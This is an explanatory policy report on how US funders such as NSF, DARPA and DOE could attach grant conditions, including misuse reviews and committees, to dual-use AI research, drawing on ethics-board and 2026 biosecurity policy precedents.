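# Using research grant conditions to govern dual-use AI research

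## Research grants, dual-use AI and the idea of attaching conditions

Governments fund a good deal of scientific research, and recipients accept certain requirements, called grant conditions, in return for the money. In the United States, a university that accepts a federal research grant agrees to report on its progress and account for its costs. If the work involves human volunteers, an ethics board usually has to approve the study before it begins.

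Some researchers want to use grant conditions to govern dual-use AI research, which in the broad sense means research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The American funders they name are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports university research; the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research with military promise; and the Department of Energy (DOE), which funds physics and computing, among much else. These agencies would require researchers to identify risky projects and submit them to a committee, which would check the results before release. An institution that broke the rules would lose its funding. Advocates like the idea because the agencies already award the grants and set their terms, so they could act without waiting for a treaty or a new regulator. However, the conditions may not reach companies, which do much of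 the most advanced AI work and do not need grants.

### Four ways to pay for research

US agencies fund research through four legal instruments, though people often call any government research money a grant. A funder's power over a project depends on which instrument it uses.

Congress set out the main distinctions between procurement contracts, grants and cooperative agreements in the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977. Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency uses a procurement contract when its principal purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct use. It uses a grant when it wants to support an activity that serves the public and does not expect "substantial involvement" in the work. A cooperative agreement has the same public purpose, but the agency does expect to be substantially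 involved. According to the Department of Energy's *Grants/Contracts Differences*, a guide for applicants, a federal employee is substantially involved if they help to steer the research or divide resources between its sub-projects, but not if they only provide ordinary oversight.

These differences affect what a funder can control. Under a grant, the applicant defines the work, the recipient owns the intellectual property, and the agency encourages publication. Under a contract, the government describes the work, may restrict publication, and may end up owning the intellectual property. Classified work requires a contract. An agency that wants firm control over results can therefore use a contract. Grant conditions are an attempt to get some of that control while leaving scientists in charge of the science, and there is some tension between those aims. The Department of Energy's guide includes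 the warning that "requirements could convert a grant into a contract". Requiring a review committee would presumably not have that effect, because the government acquires nothing from it, but demanding particular results might.

The last instrument is the "other transaction", a research agreement that is not a contract, cooperative agreement or grant, so a rule that covered only grants would not apply to it. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* allows the Defense Department to make these agreements through DARPA and other offices. DARPA received this power in 1989, according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), and the agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchasing. That makes them attractive to companies that do not usually work for the military. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024)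 reports that the department went from 496 such actions in fiscal year 2017 to 4,391 in fiscal year 2022, and cites a defense official's estimate that about 80% of the agreements are for research and development. National security and procurement ethics requirements still apply, but much of the rest is negotiable.

### One project, from proposal to license

Suppose a computer scientist wants to train a model that steers a small drone through a collapsed building without satellite navigation. The stated use is search and rescue. She is the principal investigator (the researcher responsible for the project), and her university will receive the grant money.

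When a researcher submits a proposal, the NSF judges its technical merit. The agency has the most leverage at this stage, because it can reject the proposal or refuse to read any application that lacks a statement of risks.

If the NSF approves the proposal, it sends the university the terms of the award, which must include any condition meant to bind the later stages. The university can then accept or decline. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that universities conduct a review before accepting money from a defense agency, or from any funder that explicitly asks for dual-use research. An administrator would have ten days to write a memo on foreseeable military uses, and a committee would have thirty days to decide. If the committee missed its deadline, the funding would be approved by default. The rescue drone project would probably not trigger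 this review, because the NSF is not a defense agency and the proposal mentions only rescue work.

During the research, a grantee reports at least once a year, and the agency releases money for the next budget period in response to those reports. The agency can therefore ask questions regularly and withhold the next installment if it dislikes the answers. These checks can come too late, because a lab can train and release a model between two annual reports.

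When the researcher is ready to publish, she has a paper, some code and the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model. Under an ordinary grant, the agency encourages her to publish, so it can require a review first only if it wrote that requirement into the award. Once the weights are on a public website, nobody can undo their release. Sahoo and colleagues concede that a repository cannot stop people from downloading a model, modifying it and passing it on.

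Finally, a drone manufacturer asks for a license. The university owns the intellectual property, so its technology transfer office negotiates the terms, and the NSF takes no part. Sahoo and colleagues would require another risk memo, use restrictions approved by the committee, annual reports on where the manufacturer has deployed the technology, and a right to audit. The grant may well have ended by this stage, leaving the funder only the threat of refusing the university's next application.

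The funder therefore has the most leverage at the start, when people know least about what the project will produce. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem in a survey of people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Respondents mostly discussed misuse while choosing a topic or writing the paper, and seldom after submission. Yet the harm is often easier to see once the code or model exists, so researchers have to agree to a condition on publication or licensing before anyone has seen the work it will apply to.

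### Two meanings of dual-use

Whether the rescue drone counts as dual-use depends on the definition, and two are in circulation.

The older sense of "dual-use" concerns military applications. The European Union definition quoted by Kaffee and colleagues covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. Autonomous navigation is a clear AI example, because the same methods can guide a delivery van and an army vehicle. Sahoo and colleagues point out that DARPA-funded research has ended up in military ground and air vehicles.

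The newer definition, from Kaffee and colleagues, describes dual use as the malicious reuse of research products that their makers developed without harmful intent. For example, a propagandist can use a language model built to summarize documents to flood social media with invented posts. This counts as dual use even if no military is involved. Manipulation of this sort was among the harms that the survey's respondents listed most often. The definition deliberately excludes unintended side effects, such as gender bias in machine translation, and tools whose main purpose is harmful.

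A funder that worries about military use will want to know who is getting the technology and what they plan to do with it. Export control rules suit this concern. Under them, governments list sensitive items, license their transfer and make the buyer commit to a particular end use. If the funder worries about misuse, it has to ask what the most malicious person could do with the technology. A buyer's signed promise helps little if anyone can download the weights, so the funder would do better to test what models can do and restrict the release of dangerous ones. US biology policy, including the July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research, is closer to the second approach.

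The two kinds of rule also classify the same project differently. A military screen would let the document summarizer through because it has no military customer, but would stop the drone as soon as an army wanted to buy it. A misuse screen might well pass the drone, because many people regard their own country's armed forces as a legitimate user. Kaffee and colleagues build a similar distinction into their definition, which focuses on "violence" and sets aside "sanction", meaning force that those in power consider justified. Under the military definition, nearly everything DARPA funds is dual-use or plainly military, more or less by design, so a rule for "dual-use research" would either cover nearly all of the agency's portfolio or need a further test.

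### The proposal from Sahoo and colleagues

The most explicit plan for AI grant conditions comes from the same March 2026 paper by Sahoo and colleagues, an independent researcher and three co-authors with posts at Meta, Amazon Web Services, Stanford and Northeastern University. The plan aims to stop militarization. It would give institutions a veto, a formal power to halt the transfer or use of research when there is a credible risk that someone will turn it into a weapon or a tool of abusive surveillance.

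They argue that AI researchers already write plenty of ethics statements, and that these rarely stop anything. They give three reasons. First, responsibility is spread across researchers, universities, licensing offices and procurement chains, so no one has both the authority and the duty to say no. Second, a university that turns down military money falls behind one that takes it. Third, the paperwork replaces the decision, since everyone can point to a document showing that they considered the matter.

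Funders offer a promising way to address competition in particular, because if every grantee faces the same rule, no university falls behind another by obeying it. This works only among institutions that want grants, and a company that doesn't want one can carry on as before.

Grant conditions are one of five routes that Sahoo and colleagues describe, alongside changes to university licenses, conference rules, online repositories and professional norms. A funder would impose five requirements:

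1. The institution identifies research that falls into designated dual-use categories.
2. It sets up a veto committee with a specified membership, written procedures and protected authority.
3. The committee reviews dual-use research before publication, licensing or partnership.
4. An institution that violates the arrangement becomes ineligible for future funding.
5. The institution keeps public records of the committee's decisions.

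They also draft a clause that the NSF might use. It would require a university to create a Dual-Use Research Governance Committee with at least two faculty members, one specialist in ethics or policy, and two representatives of communities that the research might affect. Any work under the grant that involved autonomous systems would go to this committee before publication, licensing or a commercial partnership, and the university would keep the committee's decisions on public record.

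The clause is a good deal weaker than the argument around it. It obliges the university to have the committee review the work, but it does not oblige anyone to obey the committee, and it contains no penalty. Sahoo and colleagues supply both elsewhere. The fourth requirement already makes violators ineligible for funding, and a separate sample regulation would have institutions follow the committee's recommendations or lose eligibility for new awards until they comply. But a university that signed only the NSF clause would be bound by neither. The trigger is odd too. Sahoo and colleagues open their paper with the militarization of large reasoning models, yet the clause covers "autonomous systems", a term they leave undefined. It would catch a robot that stacks warehouse shelves. Whether it would catch a language model that helps to pick military targets is anyone's guess. (They also say elsewhere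 that a veto should not apply to publication at all, which is hard to square with the third requirement.)

They concede four weaknesses in the funding route. Researchers, universities and defense contractors may oppose it politically. Without coordination between countries, one nation's conditions lose much of their effect. Institutions might comply only on paper, by setting up committees that cannot stop anything. And universities may resist what they see as government overreach.

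The most damaging of these risks is compliance only on paper, because the veto was supposed to prevent it. A committee without real power would produce the kind of document that Sahoo and colleagues criticize. Their list also omits a difficulty. They name DARPA among the agencies that could impose the conditions, but they also say, correctly, that DARPA funds research to develop military capabilities. It is hard to see why such an agency would pay universities to maintain committees whose job is to block military use. The requirements do not depend on that aim, though. A funder could adopt all five but replace the military definition of dual-use with the misuse definition, and even a defense agency might accept the result.

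### The model: ethics boards for research on people

Sahoo and colleagues write that funding agencies "rarely condition grants on governance requirements". Yet their own best precedent, the institutional review board, is a grant requirement. These boards are US committees that protect human research subjects. In 1966, the US Public Health Service required every research institution that took its grants to set up a review committee, according to the National Academies. The modern rule is stricter. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an institution must assure the funding agency in writing that it will comply, and it generally has to certify that a board has approved a study before the study starts. A board has at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. It can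 approve a project, demand changes or reject it, and it can later suspend or end its approval. University officials may block an approved project, but they can't approve one without the board. The arrangement is still spreading. Under a rule that appeared in the Federal Register (2024), AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteering and national service, would fund research on people only on these terms.

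Imposing a condition on grantees does not necessarily restrain the funder's own research. The Public Health Service imposed the grant condition on universities in 1966 while it was running the Tuskegee study, in which it left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and it continued the study until 1972. Sahoo and colleagues trace the boards to the study and the scandal that followed its exposure that year, but the grant condition was already six years old by then.

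Ethics boards do not examine harm to society, for two reasons found in the text of the rule. First, it defines a "human subject" as a living individual whom the researcher studies through direct contact, or through identifiable private information or biological samples. If the rescue drone learns entirely in simulation, the project has no human subjects and needs no board review. Second, when a board does review a project, the rule bars it from considering the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Its members weigh the risks to participants against the benefits to participants and the importance of what the study may teach. They can usually do this from the research plan, because the participants are identifiable and the procedure is known, whereas a committee on dual-use AI would have to predict what strangers will do with the results years later. Sahoo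 and colleagues acknowledge that ethics boards have no authority over dual-use concerns or later uses of published work. They can copy the boards' membership rules and power to reject projects, but they need a different standard for deciding which projects to reject.

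## How NSF, DARPA and DOE can write a condition into an award

The ethics-board rule binds universities because it is a regulation that federal agencies adopted and must apply to their grantees. An equivalent for dual-use AI could be written into a statute, a government-wide grant regulation, an agency's standard terms, the notice that announces a funding program, or the text of a single award. Conditions that are quicker to write generally cover fewer projects and lapse sooner.

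According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), a program's authorizing statute takes precedence, followed by federal regulations, then agency guidance and the terms of the grant agreement. An official who adds a condition to an award therefore has to stay within what Congress and the regulations allow.

### Conditions from Congress

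Congress can pass a law requiring an agency to impose a condition, and the agency has to keep the condition until Congress changes the law. Passing such a law can take years, and the agency then has to carry it out.

NSF has been under an order of this kind since August 2022. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act gave the NSF director 24 months to revise the agency's instructions so that proposals include ethical and societal considerations. Applicants may describe foreseeable risks to society, including how their research could enable technologies that cause serious harm, and explain how they would reduce those risks. The director must consider the answers but decides how much weight to give them. For the rescue drone, the researcher might discuss who else would want a small aircraft that can navigate indoors without satellites.

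Because the section covers every field that NSF funds, nobody has to decide whether a project counts as AI or as dual-use. It is otherwise weak, with no committee, veto or penalty. In 2023, NSF issued a request for information asking researchers how to put the section into practice. The section's deadline passed in August 2024. The NSF proposal guide then in force, which took effect that May, did not ask applicants in general for an ethics statement. NSF opened a program in 2024 that funds research on the responsible design of technology, but it reaches only people who already want to study the subject.

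Congress can move much faster by attaching a provision to a must-pass spending bill, but the provision usually expires when the funding does. This happened in 2026 during a dispute over the rules for all federal grants.

### Government-wide rules and the August 2025 order

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes the Uniform Guidance, the rulebook for managing federal grants and cooperative agreements. OMB first issued it in 2013 and revised it in 2020 and 2024. A condition in the guidance would apply to nearly every federal research grant, and OMB would need another round of rulemaking to remove it. *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo on AI in grant programs, recommends that OMB use the guidance to require an AI risk assessment before an award.

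The latest attempt to change the guidance began in August 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking". The order gave political appointees a role in awards and directed OMB to revise the guidance, according to McDermott's *OMB proposes major overhaul of Uniform Guidance*. OMB and 41 other agencies and departments published the proposed revision on May 29, 2026. Under the proposal, agency heads would name "senior appointees" to check that each application fits the law, the agency's priorities and "the national interest". Where applicable, awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Agencies could also terminate grants more easily.

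OMB allowed 45 days for comments on the rule and wanted it in effect by October 1. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reports that OMB received almost half a million responses and that opponents threatened to sue. Congress then blocked the rule in a stopgap spending bill, which the Senate passed 90 to 6 on August 8 and the House passed 370 to 48 on September 1. The President signed it the next day. The block lasts only through December 11, when the stopgap funding ends, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

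NSF had planned to align its own grantmaking with the proposal but dropped that plan in November, at least for now (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). The rule was still a proposal on December 7. *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) describes scientists' fears that it would undercut peer review. Trump administration officials answer that grants need more transparency and oversight. The executive order remains, but without the rule its main provisions are a president's instructions to his agencies, which a later president can withdraw unilaterally.

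If the rule takes effect, a senior appointee could refuse the rescue drone as contrary to the national interest, or approve a much more dangerous project because it suits the President's priorities. This power over individual projects would not work as a grant condition, because the researcher would have no standard to meet and nobody would have to examine what other people might do with her model.

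A less noticed part of the proposal may matter more for AI because it would make OMB's future amendments to the Uniform Guidance apply automatically to every agency that joined the rulemaking. The Uniform Guidance describes itself as guidance, and at least 35 agencies have adopted it separately in their own regulations. Under the proposal, an OMB that favored misuse reviews could impose them across most of the government at once, and a later OMB could remove them just as widely.

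### Standard terms at NSF

An agency can change its own standard terms without OMB's help. NSF's Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide sets out what a proposal must contain and much of what a grantee must do. NSF revises the guide every year or so after inviting public comment.

NSF can also add a term between editions. In February 2018 it announced that universities would have to report any finding that a principal investigator on an NSF grant had committed harassment. The requirement took effect that October and applied to new awards and to existing awards when NSF added money to them. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) notes that agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun, but attaching a term to new money lets an agency apply it to some existing awards.

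A misuse condition could follow the same path, perhaps in the same eight months. NSF would add a question to the proposal guide and a term to the award requiring the university to have a committee review certain projects. NSF's reviewers already judge a proposal's "broader impacts," meaning its potential to benefit society, so a question about harm would not be a strange addition. But a later director could remove the condition in the next edition without Congress's approval.

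### What funding notices ask about AI

Agency staff can also put a condition in a notice of funding opportunity, the document that announces a program and invites applications. They can do this as soon as the next competition opens, but the condition binds only the winners of that competition unless staff copy it into the following notice.

Bateyko and Levy begin with a case from the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which in 2023 paid public housing officials for crime prevention measures, including security cameras. Some officials used the cameras with facial recognition to track tenants and find lease violations that would justify evictions. Members of Congress demanded that the department intervene, but the officials had not broken any of the grant's rules. The department banned automated surveillance in future grants but could do little about the cameras it had already paid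 for.

To find out how often agencies plan ahead for AI, Bateyko and Levy collected notices from Grants.gov, the government's central website for grant competitions. They copied the site's attachments three times between September 2023 and January 2025, kept notices from 2009 to 2024, and excluded defense and intelligence agencies, ending up with 40,514 complete notices. They searched these for 13 terms from federal AI policy, such as "machine learning", "foundation model" and "model weight", and got 633 matches. They read the matches and discarded irrelevant ones, which left 407 notices that funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it.

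Only nine of the 407 notices, about 2%, set a criterion or restriction specific to AI. By contrast, 109 suggested AI as a tool for some other purpose, and 25 concerned areas such as policing, education and health care, where a similar use of AI by a federal agency might have required extra checks.

The nine conditions that Bateyko and Levy describe vary widely. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning in a program on water pollution. The Library of Congress barred grantees from using generative AI to write teaching materials but allowed spellcheckers. A 2018 National Institute of Justice program required grantees to hand over AI tools for combating human trafficking so that a third party could audit them. None of the nine conditions would make a grantee consider how an outsider might misuse the results. The audit requirement comes closest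 to what a dual-use rule would need, because it lets someone other than the developer examine the finished system.

The figure of nine is weak evidence about NSF, DARPA and DOE. The data omit NSF, probably because it publishes its notices on its own site, and DARPA, because the study excluded defense agencies. Of the three, only DOE appears among the examples, with a 2024 program that asked applicants to describe their AI methods and name the people responsible. The study also concentrates on how grantees use AI, and a researcher who trains and releases a new model raises different problems. Bateyko and Levy acknowledge that AI may play too small a part in many programs to justify extra oversight. Still, their sample covers 16 years and dozens of agencies, so it is fair evidence that grant offices outside defense did not routinely attach AI conditions.

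President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to require federal agencies to manage the risks of their own AI systems. OMB's memo expressly exempted grants, suggesting only that grantmakers might follow the practices voluntarily. Advocacy groups had asked OMB to include grants, so Bateyko and Levy think the omission was deliberate. They read 22 agencies' compliance plans and found two passing mentions of grants. President Trump rescinded the order in early 2025 and OMB replaced the memo, but the new version doesn't cover grants either.

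In the same order's biosecurity provisions, the Biden administration attached risk controls to research funding. So it evidently had the legal power to put safety conditions on grants, and chose not to for AI.

### DARPA and terms for a single award

DARPA relies much more on individual officials. Its program managers design and run its research programs and shape its calls for proposals. A 2016 internal instruction let them add evaluation criteria to the standard ones if the additions would help in choosing proposals. A manager worried about misuse could presumably have scored applicants on their plans to prevent it, without waiting for the rest of the agency.

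After DARPA selects a proposal, a contracting officer chooses the legal instrument, regardless of what the applicant requested, and negotiates the terms. DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), an open call for proposals that runs for a year from August 28, 2026, offers cooperative agreements, procurement contracts and two kinds of other transaction, but not ordinary grants. For some proposals of up to $2 million, DARPA promises an award within 30 days of selection. An official can therefore write a condition into a single award within weeks, though it binds only that recipient and both sides can later agree to change it. The recipient can also bargain over the terms, and DARPA invites applicants to suggest edits to its published model agreement for other transactions.

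The choice of award instrument already affects which rules apply. Under the August solicitation, teams seeking a contract or an other transaction must meet a basic cybersecurity standard, but those seeking a cooperative agreement need not. An AI condition written for only one instrument would leave a similar gap, and the officer who picks the instrument could avoid the condition by choosing a different one.

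DARPA can also restrict publication. Under its *Proposer Instructions*, a team whose work is not fundamental research needs the agency's written approval to release information from the project. DARPA does not require this approval for unclassified fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Applicants may argue that their project is fundamental, but the government alone decides.

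All this makes DARPA well equipped to impose the conditions that Sahoo and colleagues want, except for the veto on military use. DARPA ranks proposals first on scientific merit and second on their contribution to its mission, which is to invest in technologies for national security. Under the second criterion, it also considers whether an applicant's intellectual property restrictions would hinder the government's "ability to transition the technology" into use. A university that reserved the right to refuse military licenses would be proposing such a restriction. If DARPA required the veto, it would have to favor proposals that help the armed forces while making applicants keep a committee that could block that help.

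A misuse review has no such conflict. It would ask whether a criminal or a hostile government could use the released results to cause harm, and DARPA already has reasons to care about that. Its Defense Sciences Office expects adversaries to "exploit available technology" and counts preventing technological surprise among its aims. The agency would need a new trigger, because it now restricts publication mainly to protect the details of military systems and critical defense technologies, and a tool that writes convincing fraudulent emails can be dangerous without revealing any such details. DARPA would also have to tell committees that use by the US armed forces is not in itself misuse, or they could use the review to bring back the military veto. Peace-minded researchers would find this condition inadequate, but it is the one a defense funder could plausibly offer.

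### DOE's universities and laboratories

The Department of Energy pays for research in two ways. It gives universities grants and cooperative agreements, much as NSF does, so it could put an AI condition in a funding notice or its standard terms. It also owns 17 national laboratories. Contractors run all but one of them, and a scientist at one of these laboratories may never work under a grant agreement.

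Each DOE laboratory contract includes a list of department directives that the contractor must obey. Under the standard clause, a contracting officer can add to the list at any time without the contractor's consent, but must give notice and let the contractor explain how the change would affect costs and schedules. DOE could therefore require a misuse review in the middle of a contract, whereas a university could usually expect the terms of a running grant to hold until the next award or installment. DOE could later remove the requirement in the same way.

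The difference matters because DOE funds a lot of AI work. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year of the Genesis Mission, its program for applying AI to science. If a laboratory and a university train a model together, a condition in the university's grant does not bind the laboratory. DOE would have to write the requirement separately for each, and the two versions would have to match, or the team could assign the risky work to whichever partner had the less strict rule.

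### The terms of AI Forge

NSF and DARPA recently had a chance to design terms for AI research together. In 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led program with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing AI models. The resulting program, AI Forge, pays universities to study AI interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), AI control (keeping a system within set limits) and adversarial robustness (making a system withstand deliberate attacks). DARPA (2026) chose the research problems by drawing on a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from government.

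In June, DARPA asked universities to describe their abilities and received nearly 130 replies, according to its *AI Forge*. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the applications. A Governing Council chooses the teams, and Riverside then negotiates a subcontract with each university for a year's work. *AI Forge Program* (2026), the June request, put the likely size of a project at $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round had a cap of $1.5 million.

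GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the program's public site, sets out a fairly demanding list of terms:

- Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, and every foreign participant, including a permanent resident, needs approval before taking part in the pitch stage.
- A university may submit one proposal per round, with a letter of endorsement from its administration.
- The work must qualify as fundamental research, and the university must meet a basic cybersecurity standard.
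- Teams should release what they produce under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets almost anyone reuse and alter the material.
- Riverside must approve subcontractors and industry partners.

These terms govern who does the work and who may use the results. None of them requires the team to assess the risk of misuse or submit its results to a review committee. The separate screening for foreign influence covers the researchers, not what their work could do.

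Researchers on adversarial robustness often find attacks that defeat a model's safeguards, because they need to know what to defend against. An attack that works on one company's model may work on others, and a team that published its code under Apache 2.0 would give it to attackers as well as defenders. There is a good case for openness, since many defenders will learn about the attack only from the publication. But someone should weigh the benefit to defenders against the risk of misuse before release, and the published terms don't make anyone responsible for doing so.

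Adding a misuse review would be formally simple. AI Forge expects to invite new proposals about every six months, so the agencies could have Riverside put the review into the next round of subcontracts. They may resist because they want to move quickly. In June, DARPA asked each university whether it had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection and, if not, which terms had caused the delay. Sahoo and colleagues propose a 40-day review, so a university that waited until selection to begin could finish ten days past the 30-day mark.

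## The 2026 US policy on high-risk biology as a working example

Biologists who want federal money already face the kind of misuse review that AI Forge lacks. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, includes much of what Sahoo and colleagues want for AI. Researchers have to identify risky projects, universities have to set up committees to examine them, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding for years. The policy also addresses AI models that design biological agents, mostly by exempting them.

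The policy began with Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on May 5, 2025, directing agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. Scientists had debated for decades whether an accident in such an experiment could start a pandemic, and COVID-19 intensified the debate. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the order came one day before an earlier policy was due to take effect, and it gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace that policy. OSTP took more than 14 months. In the meantime, under its *Implementation Update* of May 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, stopped accepting new applications for this work and prepared to suspend existing projects.

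### The ban and the "potential" category

The ban covers work with a biological agent, meaning a microorganism, toxin or other infectious material that can harm living things, supplies or the environment. A project may count as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms", microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life
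2. disrupting people's or animals' immunity to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine
3. making the agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

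The second test is whether the project could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that stops hospitals from functioning, or trade losses in an important farm commodity. If a project meets both tests, no federal agency may fund it, in the United States or abroad.

A separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the same outcomes and could have the same consequences. Agencies may fund this work only after a federal review body has checked that it is not the banned kind.

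The two categories are hard to tell apart. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk", but it does define research as having "the potential" for an outcome if experts in the field would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but very unlikely. Reviewers therefore have to distinguish a substantial risk from a merely non-trivial one without guidance on the threshold. This is harder because, under a footnote, they are also supposed to weigh the harm against the benefit when research contributes to vaccines or treatments. Such weighing would be sensible in a review, but it is odd in a ban on research that, according to the first page, nobody should do "in any circumstance".

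The policy also bans some research because of who does it and where. Agencies may not fund life sciences research in a "country of concern", or research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. In other countries with weak oversight, an agency may fund risky work only after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to manage it.

### A tuberculosis proposal

Suppose a microbiologist wants to find out how the tuberculosis bacterium becomes resistant to a new drug, so that doctors can tell early when the drug is failing. Before she applies for a federal grant, she must decide whether her project is banned, "potential" or neither, and sign an attestation saying so. Every applicant for federal life sciences money must do this, including those whose work is plainly harmless.

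Drug resistance is on the list of outcomes, so her answer depends on the consequences. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so an escaped strain might not overwhelm any hospitals. But a drug-resistant strain is worse than a treatable one. To be safe, she attests that the project is "potential" research. Her university must then attest that she has classified it correctly, and a designated university official certifies "under penalty of law" that the application is accurate.

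She also has to work with the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people who know enough biology to judge the project and have no conflict of interest. The policy encourages the university to add people from the local community but does not require it, whereas ethics boards must include an outsider. She and the committee must write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the proposal goes to the agency.

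If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must describe changes to the experiments, such as switching to a weakened strain, that will keep them from becoming banned research. It must also include safeguards, which can include cybersecurity, restricted access to the laboratory, and limits on transferring the technology. Confusingly, the definitions state that this is not a plan for allowing "potential" research, although the review is meant to decide whether to allow it. The intent may be that the changes should remove the danger altogether, in which case a project would be approved because the changes had taken it out of the category that needs approval.

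The agency passes these documents to the "independent third-party review body", a single committee for the whole federal government. Its members are to be officials and specialists in fields that include microbiology, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity. "Third-party" is an overstatement, because the funding agencies set up the committee and partly staff it with officials, but the arrangement takes the review away from the agency that wants to fund the project.

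The review body should finish within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days if an agency head asks for an expedited review because of a declared emergency or a critical national security need. Nothing happens automatically if the review is late. Ninety days is more than twice the 40 days that Sahoo and colleagues allow for an entire university review of an AI project. The body then sends the agency a "final recommendation", and the agency decides.

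If the agency funds the project, the microbiologist and the committee must accept the mitigation plan as a term of the award. The committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan, and sends any changes to the agency for approval. If the risk grows, she must halt the work and notify the committee, the university's designated official and the agency. If the work may have crossed into the banned category, she must stop immediately and notify all three within 24 hours. The 24-hour duty applies to every federally funded life scientist, including those who went through no review after attesting that their projects were harmless.

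AI funders could probably copy this last duty most easily. A grantee who discovers halfway through training that a model can do something dangerous currently has no standard duty to tell the funder before the next annual report. A 24-hour reporting rule would fix that without requiring applicants to predict the discovery in their proposals, although someone would have to define "dangerous" clearly enough for grantees to recognize it.

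### Penalties, audits and other people's money

Agencies have until January 16, 2027, which is 180 days after the policy's date, to put three terms into every life sciences grant, cooperative agreement, contract and other transaction. The policy names all four instruments, so an official can't avoid the terms by choosing one over another.

Under the first term, the recipient confirms that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The word comes from the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, and gives the government a basis for a fraud case against anyone who signs a false attestation. The second term allows an agency to treat a researcher's violation as a violation by the employer. Under the third, an institution that neglects its duties may lose its current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences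 funding for up to five years. Researchers face the same five-year maximum.

Agencies may impose these penalties for deliberately signing a false attestation, but also for "failure to recognize and report" dangerous research that nobody anticipated. An honest scientist who misses a danger could in principle lose her funding, as could one who hides it. Agencies can choose not to impose the penalties, and the deterrent effect will depend on how they use that discretion. The ineligibility covers only life sciences funds, so a university that broke the rules could still receive money for physics and computing. An AI version would have to specify which grants are at stake when a computer science department breaks the rules.

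The process begins with the researcher's own judgment, and a wrong "no" keeps a project from reaching either committee. The policy has two protections against this. Agency staff must read the attestations for proposals they are considering and look for risky research that applicants missed. The federal review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of all negative attestations each year. The policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit none and still comply. Since nearly every applicant will presumably attest that their work is harmless, auditing even a few percent could mean a lot of reading.

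Using a foundation's money doesn't free a university from all of these duties. If it receives any federal life sciences funding, it must evaluate all the life sciences research on its premises, whoever pays for it. Each year, it must also tell its main federal funder about any banned or "potential" research that others support. The ban itself applies only to federally funded research. If a foundation paid for the tuberculosis project, the university would have to report it, but the federal body would not review it, and even an experiment clearly within the banned category could go ahead. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping such work everywhere would take an act of Congress. The policy only strongly encourages institutions with no federal funding to set up similar reviews, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they apply for federal money later.

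For AI, the duty to report outside work could be more useful than the ban, because a university laboratory may train its most capable models with a company's money. The funder would at least learn that the models existed.

### From lists of pathogens to judgments of consequence

Earlier US policies relied on lists. The government issued a policy for universities in September 2014 and gave them a year to comply (NIH, 2014). That policy and a companion from 2012 applied to certain experiments with a limited set of pathogens and toxins. Universities could review other work, but this would not bring it under federal oversight, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the federal health preparedness office.

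The 2024 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* lengthened the list and added a second tier. Category 1 covered experiments that were likely enough to produce one of nine outcomes in a listed agent and that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. Category 2 covered work that might create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and it required department-level review. The agency could approve work in either category if it judged that the benefits justified the risks. The policy was due to take effect the day after the executive order.

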